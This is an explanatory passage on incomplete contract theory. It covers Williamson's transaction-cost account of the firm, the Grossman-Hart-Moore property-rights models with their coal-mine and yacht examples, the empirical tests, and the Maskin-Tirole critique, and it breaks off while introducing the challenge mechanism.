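# Incomplete contract theory: Williamson, Grossman, Hart and Moore, and the dispute over its foundations

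## Why contracts have gaps, and Williamson's account of the firm

Incomplete contract theory is a branch of economics about agreements that leave out decisions or situations that will matter to the people who sign them. Economists use it to explain why firms exist, why one company buys another instead of trading with it, and how investors and managers divide control. Oliver Williamson, an American economist, built the first systematic version from 1971, called transaction-cost economics. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore followed in 1986 and 1990 with a mathematical version, called property-rights theory. Williamson shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, and Hart shared it in 2016. Both versions assume that intelligent parties cannot find a way around the gaps in their contracts, an assumption that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole attacked in the late 1990s.

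### Complete and incomplete contracts

In a complete contract, hidden information and hidden actions are the only limits on what the parties can agree. A fire insurer cannot watch how carefully its customers handle matches, and a buyer may not know a seller's true costs. The parties can easily foresee what may happen, write it down, and get a court to enforce it. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the printed version of his Nobel lecture, recalls that until 1983 the formal literature dealt only with complete contracts.

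An incomplete contract leaves out decisions or situations that will matter to the parties. Lawyers have long known that most real contracts are incomplete. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, adds examples from government, such as the US State Department's task of promoting "the long-range security and well-being of the United States", which does not list the events that would call for one policy or another. He calls a simple agreement only "apparently incomplete" if it already gives the parties the best outcome they could have reached. He also complains that the literature has no clear definition of an incomplete contract. In practice, he thinks, it is whatever remains after a modeller has ruled out some of the contracts that the parties might have signed.

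Economists usually justify ruling them out with one or more of three reasons, which Tirole lists:

- Unforeseen contingencies. The parties cannot define in advance the events that may occur or the actions that may become possible. Tirole's own example is the lecture behind his article, which he agreed to give with no precise measure of what a proper lecture on the subject would be.
- The cost of writing. Even people who could foresee every event might find the events too numerous to describe.
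- The cost of enforcing. A court has to understand the terms and check whether the events in question took place. Some facts are observable but not verifiable: both parties know them and neither could prove them to a judge. How hard a manager has worked is a common example.

Tirole reports that most economists find some merit in these reasons but few are comfortable with them. In their critique, he and Maskin mainly question whether unforeseen contingencies restrict what rational parties can achieve.

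### Hold-up

Hart uses the standard example of a power plant beside a coal mine to show the harm that gaps can do. An electricity company considers building a plant next to a mine to burn its coal. The company and the mine's owner sign a contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal for many years. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, so purity is hard to define in advance. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine's owner to deliver it.

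The two sides can renegotiate, replacing the contract's terms by mutual consent. But the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because the company's plant stands next to the mine and bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. The plant is a relationship-specific investment, worth more inside this trading relationship than outside it. Exploiting a partner's dependence after the partner has invested is called hold-up.

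Hold-up can prevent worthwhile investment as well as move money from one owner to the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that building beside the mine costs the company $100 million more than building at a site midway between several mines, but later saves $160 million in fuel and transport as long as the right coal arrives. The two owners together would gain $60 million. Once the plant is built, the company can't recover the extra $100 million, so the owners bargain only over the $160 million. If they split it equally, the company gets back $80 million of the $100 million it spent. A company that foresees this will choose the midway site, and the owners will lose the joint gain of $60 million.

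A payment in advance would solve the problem if the contract could cover the investment. The mine's owner could pay the company $50 million on condition that it builds the plant next door, and each side would be $30 million better off. Location is easy to specify in a contract, but Hart argues that other parts of the investment may not be, such as whether the company installs a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently. The company could also buy the mine, since the owner of an asset holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract omits.

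### Coase's question and Williamson's answer

In 1937, Ronald Coase pointed out that economists attributed some production to markets and some to managers without explaining what determines which is used. He argued that people organise a transaction inside a firm when that costs less than using the market.

The problem with this answer was that anyone could explain any arrangement after the fact by supposing that the alternatives had higher transaction costs. Williamson wanted predictions that could turn out to be wrong, so he needed to say which transactions are costly to carry out in markets, and why. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) traces the project partly to a year at the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice in 1966–67. Officials there tended to see unfamiliar contracts between manufacturers and dealers as attempts at monopoly, but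 Williamson suspected that some of these contracts saved costs.

Williamson starts from two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, a term he takes from Herbert Simon, which means that people try to be rational but succeed only within limits. He concludes from this that all complex contracts are incomplete. The second is opportunism, which Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". He assumes only that some people are more opportunistic than others and that nobody can easily tell in advance who they are.

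Williamson needs to assume both bounded rationality and opportunism. If the parties had unlimited rationality, they could write everything down at the start. If they were not opportunistic, they could safely leave gaps and cover them all with a single clause, in which each side promised to behave responsibly, and not to seek its own advantage, whenever circumstances changed. Such a promise is worthless among people who may lie about the circumstances, and no court can enforce anything so general.

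Contractual gaps and opportunism do little damage when both sides can walk away. A buyer of standard steel who falls out with one mill can go to another. They do more damage when an investment is relationship-specific, a property Williamson calls asset specificity. The asset may be a machine built for one customer's component, a plant next to one supplier, or a skill. Williamson illustrates the last of these with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's story of a new machine for blowing light bulbs, which was imported into Hungary and failed for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. The knowledge of how to run such a machine belonged to particular workers, and a firm that has trained such workers cannot replace them cheaply.

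Many suppliers may compete for a contract at first, but the winner then invests in specific assets. It buys special equipment and trains its staff, and by the time the contract comes up for renewal, no outsider can match its costs. The supplier's equipment is also worth little to any other buyer. Each side now has a monopoly in dealing with the other, a change Williamson later called the fundamental transformation.

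From then on, every unexpected event leads to a negotiation between two parties who cannot easily leave. Both want to adapt to the event, and each wants as much of the gain as possible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Governance* (2009), the background paper for Williamson's prize, gives two reasons why the cost of bargaining rises as the parties depend more on each other. They have more to fight over, so they spend more on fighting, and they lose more when talks fail. Williamson adds that a party may not even propose a useful change, for fear that haggling will use up the benefit.

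Independent firms can reduce the trouble by limiting what they renegotiate. Williamson observes that a request to change quantities is fairly believable, because a buyer of a specialised part can neither resell it nor find it elsewhere, but a request to change the price is suspect, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Firms therefore tend to adjust prices by formula, such as by passing on a published rise in the price of copper, and to refuse adjustments for overheads that nobody can check.

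If such devices are too weak, the remaining option is to bring both stages of production under one owner. A manager can then order the change without anybody's having to agree on a new contract. Williamson's prediction is that people will match each kind of transaction to the arrangement that handles it most cheaply, counting production costs and transaction costs together. In the 1979 article he sorts transactions by how often they recur and how specific the supplier's investment is:

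| | Standard investment | Partly specific | Highly specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occasional** | Market (standard equipment) | Contract with an arbitrator (customised equipment) | Contract with an arbitrator (building a plant) |
| **Recurrent** | Market (standard materials) | Long-term contract between separate firms (customised materials) | One firm (goods passing between adjoining plants) |

Frequency matters because special arrangements for settling disputes are expensive to set up, and only repeated use justifies the expense. Uncertainty, the third factor, makes no difference to trade in standard goods, but where investments are specific it enlarges the gaps in contracts and pushes recurrent transactions from long-term contracts towards common ownership. Williamson expects some of these transactions to move back to long-term contracts as an industry matures and surprises become rarer.

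In Williamson's account, markets still have advantages over firms. An outside supplier can pool orders from many customers and produce on a larger scale, and because it keeps its own profits, it has a strong reason to hold down costs. Williamson describes firms as having weaker incentives but stronger managerial control. They also operate under a different legal regime. Courts will hear a dispute between two companies, but they leave a firm to settle disputes between its own divisions.

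In the coal example, the loss arises because the electricity company fears hold-up and invests less, before any quarrel has begun. Williamson mentions that poor contracts discourage investment, but he attributes most of the loss to the quarrel itself and the adaptations that fail because of it. Grossman, Hart and Moore later assumed that the quarrel always ends efficiently and attributed the whole loss to investment.

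### Evidence from coal contracts

One of the best-known tests also comes from coal. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, collected 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. For each contract, he measured the length agreed at signing and the importance of relationship-specific investments. If Williamson is right, parties should sign longer contracts when these investments matter more, to avoid repeated bargaining after they have become dependent on each other.

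That is what Joskow found. According to the summary of his results in Kozhevnikova and Lange's *Determinants of Contract Duration*, contracts were longer for plants at the mouth of a mine and for plants that bought from regions with little spot trading (purchases outside long-term contracts). Western coal had less of a spot market than Appalachian coal, so Western buyers had fewer alternatives. In extreme cases, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, contracts ran for up to fifty years or one company owned both the mine and the power plant.

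Later events made it possible to test whether contracts shorten when dependence falls, as the theory predicts. Congress freed the railways to set their own prices in 1980, which made distant mines more accessible. In 1990 it introduced tradable permits for sulphur emissions, and many utilities began to blend coals or switch between them, so their boilers tied them less closely to one type. As dependence fell, contracts did become shorter. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, a study of the same industry, puts the average at about 14 years in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s. Kozhevnikova and Lange examined 1,914 contracts signed before 1999 and found that market-based regulation and the growth of spot markets were associated with shorter contracts, while location at the mine mouth was still associated with longer ones.

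The weak point in Joskow's design is that utilities choose where to build. A utility that trusts a particular mine owner may build next door and also sign for thirty years, in which case trust, rather than location, explains the long contract. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, avoided much of this problem by using the 1990 law as an outside shock and comparing how contracts changed for utilities that it affected differently. He too found wide support for the prediction.

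These studies measure contract length, which is only part of what Williamson set out to explain. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, surveyed about twenty-five years of research on ownership and judged that "virtually all predictions from transaction cost analysis" fit the data. They found the evidence especially clear for manufacturers that take over their suppliers. Joskow (2010), in *Vertical Integration*, reaches a similar conclusion and sees little support for the older view that such mergers are mainly about market power. This evidence is strong by the standards of the field, but a correlation between specific assets and common ownership does not show how common ownership helps.

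### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous single case has held up less well. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Fisher stamped the bodies with dies made for GM's cars, and Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) still list those dies among the classic examples of relationship-specific investment. The contract's exclusive-dealing clause protected Fisher because GM could not threaten to take its business elsewhere after Fisher had paid for the dies.

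Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that the clause had in turn exposed GM to hold-up. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed cars then grew far more than expected, and GM came to regard the price as too high. By the three economists' account, Fisher also refused to put its body plants next to GM's assembly plants, though this would have cut costs. By 1924 GM found the relationship intolerable, and in 1926 it bought the rest of the company. Many economists came to treat the case as the textbook proof that hold-up leads to mergers.

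Coase re-examined the historical record and rejected the story in 2000. GM had already acquired 60 per cent of Fisher's shares in 1919, so the two firms were hardly independent. Fisher had in fact built plants close to GM's. The Fisher brothers held senior positions at GM well before the merger, and Coase concluded that GM wanted to bind them more closely to the company. The other terms of the 1919 agreement fit his reading. *Contracting on Time*, drawing on Coase's article, reports that the brothers received a share of the profits, half the voting rights for five years, and guaranteed employment for five or seven years. Coase had also long pointed to A. O. Smith, a maker of car frames that invested heavily in equipment for GM and stayed independent for decades.

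Klein maintained his position, but his reply relied mainly on a dispute in the mid-1920s over a new body plant at Flint, Michigan, which he said Fisher had been unwilling to build. This claim is much narrower than the original one. Even if Klein is right about Flint, GM's majority holding in Fisher makes the case a poor illustration of what happens between separate owners. The coal studies are much better evidence for the theory.

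### Why not one large firm?

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, accepted that contracts between separate firms can work very badly, but objected that nobody had explained why a merger would help. A supplier who goes from owner to employee is just as self-interested as before, so it is not obvious why he would haggle or deceive any less. They also saw no reason why a merger should reveal anything new, since a company can arrange to audit an independent supplier just as it audits a subsidiary.

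Williamson's answer is that the head of a firm has the authority to settle disputes between divisions, and the courts will generally not reopen those decisions. This explains how the disputes end, but it is less convincing on why an employee would stop hiding information or deliberately delaying work. Grossman and Hart thought that existing theories had not even defined integration clearly enough to settle the matter.

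Grossman and Hart also argued that if mergers always reduced transaction costs, one firm would end up running the whole economy. A buyer could acquire its supplier, keep the former owner on as manager, pay the subsidiary the same price as before, and give the manager all of the subsidiary's profit as salary. The merged firm would then do no worse than the two separate ones, and it would do better if the buyer stepped in only when central direction was an improvement. The same reasoning applies to every further merger. Coase had suggested that a single owner can manage only so much, but Grossman and Hart replied that the owner can always hire another manager.

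Williamson addressed this puzzle in his 1985 book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, and returned to it in the Nobel lecture. He calls the proposed policy selective intervention and argues that it depends on promises nobody has reason to keep. The buyer must promise that the supplier's manager will keep receiving the division's profits. But the buyer now controls the accounts and can shift those profits by changing the depreciation charge or the internal price. The manager must promise to take good care of equipment he no longer owns, and neglect is discovered late and is hard to prove. The buyer must also promise to intervene only when the firm as a whole gains, and to report and share that gain honestly, although he is the one who declares what the circumstances were. A manager who expects the buyer to break these promises will not work as he did when he owned the business.

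Grossman and Hart reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. The powers an owner acquires in a merger are those that nobody could list in the contract, so he cannot sign an enforceable promise about when he will use them.

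## Ownership as the right to decide what the contract omits

In Grossman and Hart's theory, owning an asset means holding its residual control rights. Their example is a publisher that hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The contract has no provision for a second print run, and the publisher then learns that more copies would sell. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print them. If the printer owns it, he can refuse, so the publisher has to offer him a good share of the extra profit. If the publisher owns it, the publisher can order the second run.

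The second run will probably go ahead in both cases, since both sides can gain from it. Ownership changes how they divide the gain, and people who foresee the division will invest accordingly.

The parties could instead write particular rights into the contract. For example, an electricity company could pay for the right to choose which part of a mine its coal comes from. This works for a single right, but running a mine involves many decisions, and which ones matter will depend on the circumstances. Buying the mine transfers all the unlisted rights at once.

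Grossman and Hart therefore define a firm as the assets it owns, and they give little weight to whether its workers are employees or contractors. In the eighteenth century, much of shoemaking moved from workers' homes into factories. Even if workers earned the same rate per shoe in both places, the factory was more integrated by this definition because its owner owned more of the machines.

### The 1986 model

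Two firms trade with each other, and each has a manager who receives everything his firm earns. They sign a contract, and each manager then makes a relationship-specific investment. Later they decide how to use the two firms' assets and collect the benefits. Grossman and Hart write manager *i*'s benefit, after subtracting the cost of his investment, as

Bᵢ[aᵢ, φᵢ(q₁, q₂)]

Here aᵢ is his investment, q₁ and q₂ are the decisions about how to use each firm's assets, and φᵢ measures how well those decisions suit him.

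The first contract cannot cover the investments, the decisions or the benefits, and the model needs all three restrictions. If the contract could fix the decisions, each manager would keep the full return on his own investment and would choose the right amount. If it could fix the investments, the managers would agree on the right ones. If it could cover the benefits, one manager could transfer his to the other, and they would have nothing to disagree about. Under these restrictions, the contract can only assign ownership and set a payment between the managers. Grossman and Hart concede that this is a very strong assumption, since real firms can at least contract on quantities.

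When it is time to use the assets, the managers can see which decisions matter and can sign a new contract about them. They have the same information and bargaining costs them nothing, so they always agree on the decisions that maximise their joint benefit. Each manager receives what he would have had without a deal, plus half the gain from making one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager can invest another $80. This would raise his benefit by $100 if the two sides make a deal and by $40 if they do not. He keeps all of the $40 because it improves his position before bargaining starts. The other $60 exists only if there is a deal, so he gets half of it. His total return is $70, less than the $80 he would spend, so he does not invest, although the two managers together would have gained $20.

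The general condition for the investment he chooses is

½ ∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ (no deal) + ½ ∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ (deal) = 0

The efficient investment satisfies a simpler condition:

∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ (deal) = 0

Each term measures how a little more investment changes the manager's benefit after costs. In deciding how much to invest, he gives half the weight to an outcome that never happens, because that outcome determines where the bargaining starts. A homeowner does something similar when she gets a second offer she does not intend to accept.

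Ownership matters because it determines who would make the decisions if the talks failed. In the example, owning the other firm's assets as well might raise the manager's no-deal return from $40 to $70. His total return would then be $85, and he would invest. But the other manager's no-deal return would fall because he would lose those assets.

Grossman and Hart compare three ownership structures. They assume that an investment pays better when the decisions about the assets suit the investor better.

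| Who owns the assets | What happens if talks fail | Manager 1's investment | Manager 2's investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manager owns his own firm | Each decides for himself, with no coordination | Moderate, usually too low | Moderate, usually too low |
| Manager 1 owns both firms | Manager 1 decides everything to suit himself | Too high | Too low |
| Manager 2 owns both firms | Manager 2 decides everything to suit himself | Too low | Too high |

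A sole owner invests too much because, leaving aside what the other manager pays him to accept the efficient compromise, he would do better without a deal. Separate ownership is best when both managers' investments matter. A single owner is best when his investment matters much more than the other manager's, provided that his overinvestment does not cost too much. Separate ownership is almost perfectly efficient when each manager cares almost exclusively about how his own firm's assets are used. If manager 2 hardly cares how either firm's assets are used, it is almost perfectly efficient for manager 1 to own both firms.

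In *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, Moore compares assets to a fixed number of bargaining chips, a comparison he believes comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. A merger moves chips from one manager to the other, so it strengthens one manager's incentives and weakens the other's. Grossman and Hart can therefore explain why the size of firms is limited without assuming a separate disadvantage such as bureaucracy.

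### The yacht

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to any number of people and assets, including employees who own nothing. They also reduced ownership to the power to exclude other people from an asset. Their introductory example involves a luxury yacht, a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who entertains on board.

Learning a new cuisine would cost the chef 100. The meals would be worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else, and the chef can use the skill only on this yacht. The chef and the tycoon could easily find another skipper. Nobody can write a long-term contract, so they bargain after the chef has learned the cuisine, and everyone whose agreement is necessary gets an equal share of the 240.

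If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. He would receive a third of 240, or 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement. He would then receive 120, so he learns it. He would also receive 120 if he owned the yacht himself.

Now suppose the skipper can invest too. For 100 he can study the history of the local islands and plan a better route, which is worth another 240 to the tycoon. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper has to share this gain with both the chef and the tycoon. He would get 80, so he does not invest. If the skipper owns it, the chef does not invest, for the same reason. Both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht, and the total gain after costs is then 280 instead of 140. The tycoon should own the yacht even though he makes no investment, because the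 other two need his agreement whoever owns it.

In the last version, other customers can use the yacht, so the chef and the skipper no longer depend on the tycoon. The tycoon can now invest as well, for instance by planning his entertaining for the year. Each person's investment adds 240. The yacht consists of a galley and a hull, and neither is any use without the other. Each person's return on his own investment, before costs, depends on who owns the two parts:

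| Ownership | Chef | Skipper | Tycoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef owns the galley, skipper owns the hull | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Chef owns both | 240 | 120 | 120 |

The chef gains from single ownership because he no longer needs the skipper's permission, and the tycoon gains because he deals with one owner instead of two. The skipper loses nothing, since he could not use the hull without the chef's galley anyway.

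Hart and Moore's general model divides the gains by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Under this rule, each person gets the average amount they would add by joining the group if people joined in random order. If a project needs three people, the last to join adds the project's whole value. Each has a one-in-three chance of being last, so each gets a third.

With this rule they prove that an indispensable person should own the asset. A person is indispensable to an asset if, without that person, it adds nothing to the return on anyone else's investment. They also prove that assets useless without each other should have the same owner. Unrelated assets should have different owners, because a common owner would only add another person to bargain with. If a project needs more than half of a group but no particular member, the group should control the asset by majority vote, which may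 explain why some professionals form partnerships.

Some of these results depend on the kind of investment. Hart and Moore assume that people invest in their own skills, and conclude that two people should never both hold a veto over the same asset. If two people build a machine together to sell it, joint ownership may be better, since a sole owner could keep all the proceeds. Hart and Moore also assume that everyone tends to invest too little. Where people would invest too much, it may be better to split up complementary assets.

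### The disagreement with Williamson

In Williamson's theory, a firm depends on a manager's authority to give orders. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz questioned whether employers have this authority. An employer can dismiss a worker who refuses an order, they argued, but a customer can "dismiss" a grocer just as easily by shopping elsewhere. Hart and Moore reply that the difference is who controls the assets. A customer who leaves cannot take the grocer's shop from him, but a shop's owner can dismiss its manager and keep the shop, so a manager who wants to go on working there has a reason to please the owner.

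If power comes from assets, owning an asset gives little power when the people who run it are irreplaceable. Hart points out that an electricity company would gain little by buying a coal mine that only its present manager could run, because the manager could still demand a huge raise for switching to low-ash coal.

Williamson also disagrees with Grossman, Hart and Moore about whether the loss comes mainly from later quarrels, as he holds, or from distorted investment. He therefore classes their property-rights theory with theories of how to set incentives in advance, and his own with theories of how to govern a relationship afterwards.

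Williamson's main objection is that his rivals assume that bargaining after the fact is costless, which removes the problem he considers most important. In their models, firms always adapt efficiently to events, so it makes no difference how managers give orders or how courts treat disputes. He also took up a point from the economist David Kreps, who found it strange that people who cannot write a complete contract can still foresee exactly how they will fare without one. Williamson's point about the new owner's control of the accounts also counts against the model's assumption that each manager keeps his own firm's earnings after a merger.

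Hart and Moore acknowledged that costless bargaining was a strong assumption, but they argued that relaxing it might not change much. If every new agreement has a small chance of falling through, the parties should arrange ownership so that they need as few agreements as possible, which again means giving assets to indispensable people and keeping complementary assets together. This argument is a good defence of their predictions about who should own what, but it is less help in explaining the quarrels that Williamson describes. Moore later wrote that inefficiency after the fact seems even more important than hold-up.

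In 1987, Grossman and Hart also published a model without investments or renegotiation. The contract sets one price if the parties trade and another if they do not. Under separate ownership, both sides must agree to trade, and some worthwhile trades fail because the fixed prices would leave one side worse off. If the buyer has control, he can insist on trading even when the goods cost the seller more than they are worth to the buyer. Who has control therefore affects which mistakes the parties make. Moore prefers this cruder model as a guide for future research.

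He also points out that the sensible predictions of the better-known theory depend on assumptions about how access to assets changes the return on investment, and on the rule for bargaining. David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed in 1998 that a different rule can change the predictions radically. Suppose the managers split the total equally unless one of them could do better by leaving, in which case he gets what he could earn elsewhere. If owning an asset raises what he could earn elsewhere, but leaving still pays less than the equal split, the asset has no effect on his investment. If the asset makes leaving pay more than the equal split, he invests only to raise what he could earn elsewhere, and taking the asset away from him may make him invest more.

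### Evidence from insurance and trucking

The large body of evidence for Williamson's theory does little to settle this dispute. Whinston (2003), in *On the Transaction Cost Determinants of Vertical Integration*, compared it with the predictions of property-rights theory and concluded that it "sheds little light" on whether that theory is right. Williamson expects more mergers when the two sides would lose more by parting. In property-rights theory, the prediction also depends on whose investment would respond to a change of owner. If the supplier's effort matters most, a merger that turns him into an employee could make things worse. A direct test would require figures on investments that contracts cannot cover and on what those investments would have earned under a different owner, and such figures are very hard to obtain.

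Grossman and Hart applied their model to American insurance, where the asset is the list of clients. An agent can move his clients to another insurer only if he owns the list. Agents can win renewals by choosing suitable policies and handling claims quickly, and insurers pay them for this through commissions on renewals. But an insurer that owns the list may raise its prices and drive the clients away, and the agent then loses his commissions. If the agent owns the list, however, the insurer has less reason to spend money on attracting clients.

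Agents should therefore own the list when renewals depend heavily on their work. This is more often true of property and casualty insurance, which usually runs for short terms, than of life insurance. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums in property and casualty insurance and about 12 per cent in life insurance. Within life insurance, about 46 per cent of agents said they frequently placed term policies, which cover a few years, with companies that let agents keep the list, compared with 19 per cent for whole-life policies. These differences fit the theory, although the products also differ in other ways that could affect ownership.

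Trucking provides a better test because a new technology changed what contracts could cover. A company cannot easily tell how a distant driver treats its truck, but a driver who owns the truck pays for the damage himself. On-board computers record how a truck is driven, so the company can reward good driving directly. If drivers own trucks because contracts cannot cover their driving, the computers should make driver ownership less common.

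Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that driver ownership fell where companies adopted the computers, especially for long hauls, on which drivers had been more likely to own their trucks. Drivers who did not own their trucks also drove better with the computers than without them. That finding is important because it concerns the behaviour that ownership is supposed to influence. However, companies chose where to install the computers, and some may have installed them where they already planned to replace owner-drivers with employees.

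The results bear on Williamson's theory of bargaining costs as well as on property-rights theory. In the later version of the paper, Baker and Hubbard explain truck ownership as a compromise between good driving and the cost of bargaining with drivers who own their trucks. Better information does not always favour larger firms. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2003) studied how the spread of different kinds of on-board computer between 1987 and 1997 affected whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Features that improved drivers' incentives led companies to use their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers assign trucks to loads favoured outside carriers.

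### Private prisons

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used the theory in 1997 to ask when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a private company to run it. Their main example was prisons. If a contract could cover everything, the choice would make no difference, because the government could demand the same treatment of prisoners from a company as from its own staff. Actual contracts with prison companies are detailed, covering food, hygiene, health care and education, but the three economists argued that the contracts leave important gaps over the use of force and the quality of the guards.

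A private contractor can use these gaps to save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, who may not know how to deal with violence. In the model, the government renegotiates if the harm exceeds the saving, but the contractor still has too strong an incentive to look for savings that reduce quality. If the government owns the prison, it can forbid the warden to hire such guards.

Public ownership weakens the incentive to find good ideas as well as bad ones. A private warden has more reason to develop a better rehabilitation programme or a harmless way of cutting costs, because he can use it without the government's permission and keep more of the gain. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that the case for private management is weak for maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most, and stronger for halfway houses and youth facilities. By the same reasoning, they favoured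 private companies for rubbish collection but not for the police or the army. They thought either public or private provision could be better for schools and health care, where competition strengthens the case for private provision because parents and patients, unlike prisoners, can leave a provider that cuts quality.

Hart cites evidence of more violence in private prisons, including a 2016 US Department of Justice report. The model predicts this, but a simple comparison of violence rates cannot show that cheaper guards are the cause, since the prisons may hold different kinds of prisoner.

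## The Maskin–Tirole critique and the defence from renegotiation

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) took up the same puzzle as Kreps, that people who cannot write a complete contract can still foresee their payoffs. They argued that such people know enough to write a contract that works as well as one describing every event. If so, the difficulty of describing the future does not explain why ownership matters.

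### Numbering what nobody can describe

A manager in the 1986 model can choose his investment if he knows how likely each payoff is, even if he doesn't know which physical events will produce it. Tirole concludes that the contingencies rational parties face are at worst indescribable, never unforeseen. The parties can foresee how a contingency will affect payoffs, even when they cannot write down its physical details in advance.

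Such parties can write their contract in terms of payoffs. Suppose a buyer and a seller expect to choose among three products but cannot yet describe them. They can still number the products 1, 2 and 3. They may foresee a situation in which product 1 is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, while the other two are worthless. For that situation, the contract can require them to trade product 1 at a price of 70. Once the products exist, the parties state which product each number refers to.

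Maskin and Tirole replace each party's payoff uᵢ(x, yᵢ), where x is a physical action and yᵢ is money, with vᵢ(k, yᵢ), where k is only a number. They compare this step to Kenneth Arrow's 1953 result that people can buy securities that pay money in each possible future, then shop for goods when that future arrives, instead of ordering particular goods in advance for every possibility.

But the seller could match the number 1 to a cheap and useless product, or the buyer could deny that the real one is worth 100 to him, and a court could not check. Here Maskin and Tirole rely on implementation theory, which grew out of a 1977 paper by Maskin and studies games that make honesty the rational choice. If several people know a fact that a court cannot verify, a well-designed game can usually get them to reveal it, as long as the fact still affects what they want. A simple example is an auction, where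 people who value an object more bid more for it. A contract can therefore usually be made to depend on a fact that is observable but not verifiable.

### The irrelevance theorem and its two conditions

Maskin and Tirole's main result, the irrelevance theorem, applies when the parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs and can commit not to renegotiate. Under two further conditions, they can then do as well with indescribable contingencies as if they could describe everything. The outcome may still be imperfect. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, points out that facts hidden from the court may limit the parties, but these facts would limit them even if they could describe every event.

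The two conditions concern situations that differ physically but leave everyone wanting the same things. No game played afterwards can tell such situations apart, because everyone has the same reasons to act in both. Maskin and Tirole call situations θ and θ′ equivalent if each action x in θ has a counterpart π(x) in θ′ such that, for both parties,

uᵢ(x, yᵢ) in θ = αᵢ uᵢ(π(x), yᵢ) in θ′ + βᵢ

where αᵢ is positive. The numbers αᵢ and βᵢ change the scale and starting point of a person's utility but do not change any choice he would make, even among gambles. A description in advance is valuable only if the parties want different outcomes in two equivalent situations. They might want this for insurance or to encourage investment, and each condition rules out one of these motives.

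The condition that rules out insurance is

α₁ = α₂

This condition means that the value of money to one party relative to the other is the same in θ and θ′, so they gain nothing by moving money between the two situations. Tirole's example of a failure is a person with a random income that nobody else can observe. Suppose his utility is −e^(−c), where c is everything he has to spend, and his income is 3 lower in a bad year. For any given payment, his utility in a bad year is then e³ times his (negative) utility in a good year, so his α is e³, while a risk-neutral insurer's α is 1. With this kind of utility, he would accept or refuse exactly the same gambles in both years, so nobody can tell from his choices which year it is. The insurer could cover him if the contract could describe the events behind a bad year and a court could verify them, but otherwise he gets no insurance.

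The condition that rules out incentives is

p(θ | e, {θ, θ′}) = p(θ | e′, {θ, θ′}) for any investments e and e′

Learning which of the two situations has occurred must reveal nothing about how much anyone invested. The ordinary relationship between an employer and an employee whose effort is hidden violates this condition. Once the employer has earned a profit, its size no longer affects what either side wants, but it is evidence of how hard the employee worked. The employer and employee can base pay on profit only if they can describe profit in advance and prove it in court. Maskin and Tirole add the case of a worker whose widget comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks. The buyer does not care about the colour, but a contract that mentions it could pay the worker for a blue widget whatever its quality, and so spare him all risk. If nobody foresees the colours, his pay has to depend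 on quality, which is partly a matter of luck.

Maskin and Tirole admit that these failures are common in contract theory generally. But they report that virtually all models in the incomplete-contract literature satisfy both conditions, so the theorem applies to those models. They therefore criticise the models' reasoning, while accepting that the cost of foreseeing and describing events matters in real life.

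### Bargaining power without ownership

A contract could also assign bargaining power directly, without transferring assets. Hart shows this with the coal mine. The contract only has to provide that, in any renegotiation, the electricity company makes an offer that the mine's manager can accept or refuse, and that the manager pays a heavy penalty for making a counteroffer. It need not mention the quantity, quality or price of the coal. If low-ash coal costs 10 to produce, the company offers slightly more than 10. The manager may threaten to refuse, but at the deadline a small profit is better than none. The company keeps nearly all the gain, so it can safely build beside the mine without buying it.

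The penalty is unnecessary. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, studied contracts under which both sides can send offers, trade, and then sign one of the offers. If coal delivered without a signed offer counts as a gift, the manager will sign the company's low offer to avoid giving the coal away, and the company will never sign her high one.

This contract gives the manager no incentive to cut her cost. If she finds a way to lower it from 10 to 8, the company cuts its offer by 2 and takes the whole saving. Ownership seems useful again, because a manager who owns the mine can threaten to sell elsewhere, and a lower cost makes selling elsewhere more profitable. Maskin and Tirole reply that the contract could give her the same reward directly, if she can be induced to report her cost honestly.

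### The challenge mechanism

A challenge mechanism is a contract clause under which one party reports a fact and the other may dispute it, with fines and a test trade to give both parties an incentive to be honest. The idea comes from a 1988 article by John Moore and Rafael Repullo. Maskin and Tirole later used it against property-rights theory, which Moore also helped to develop.

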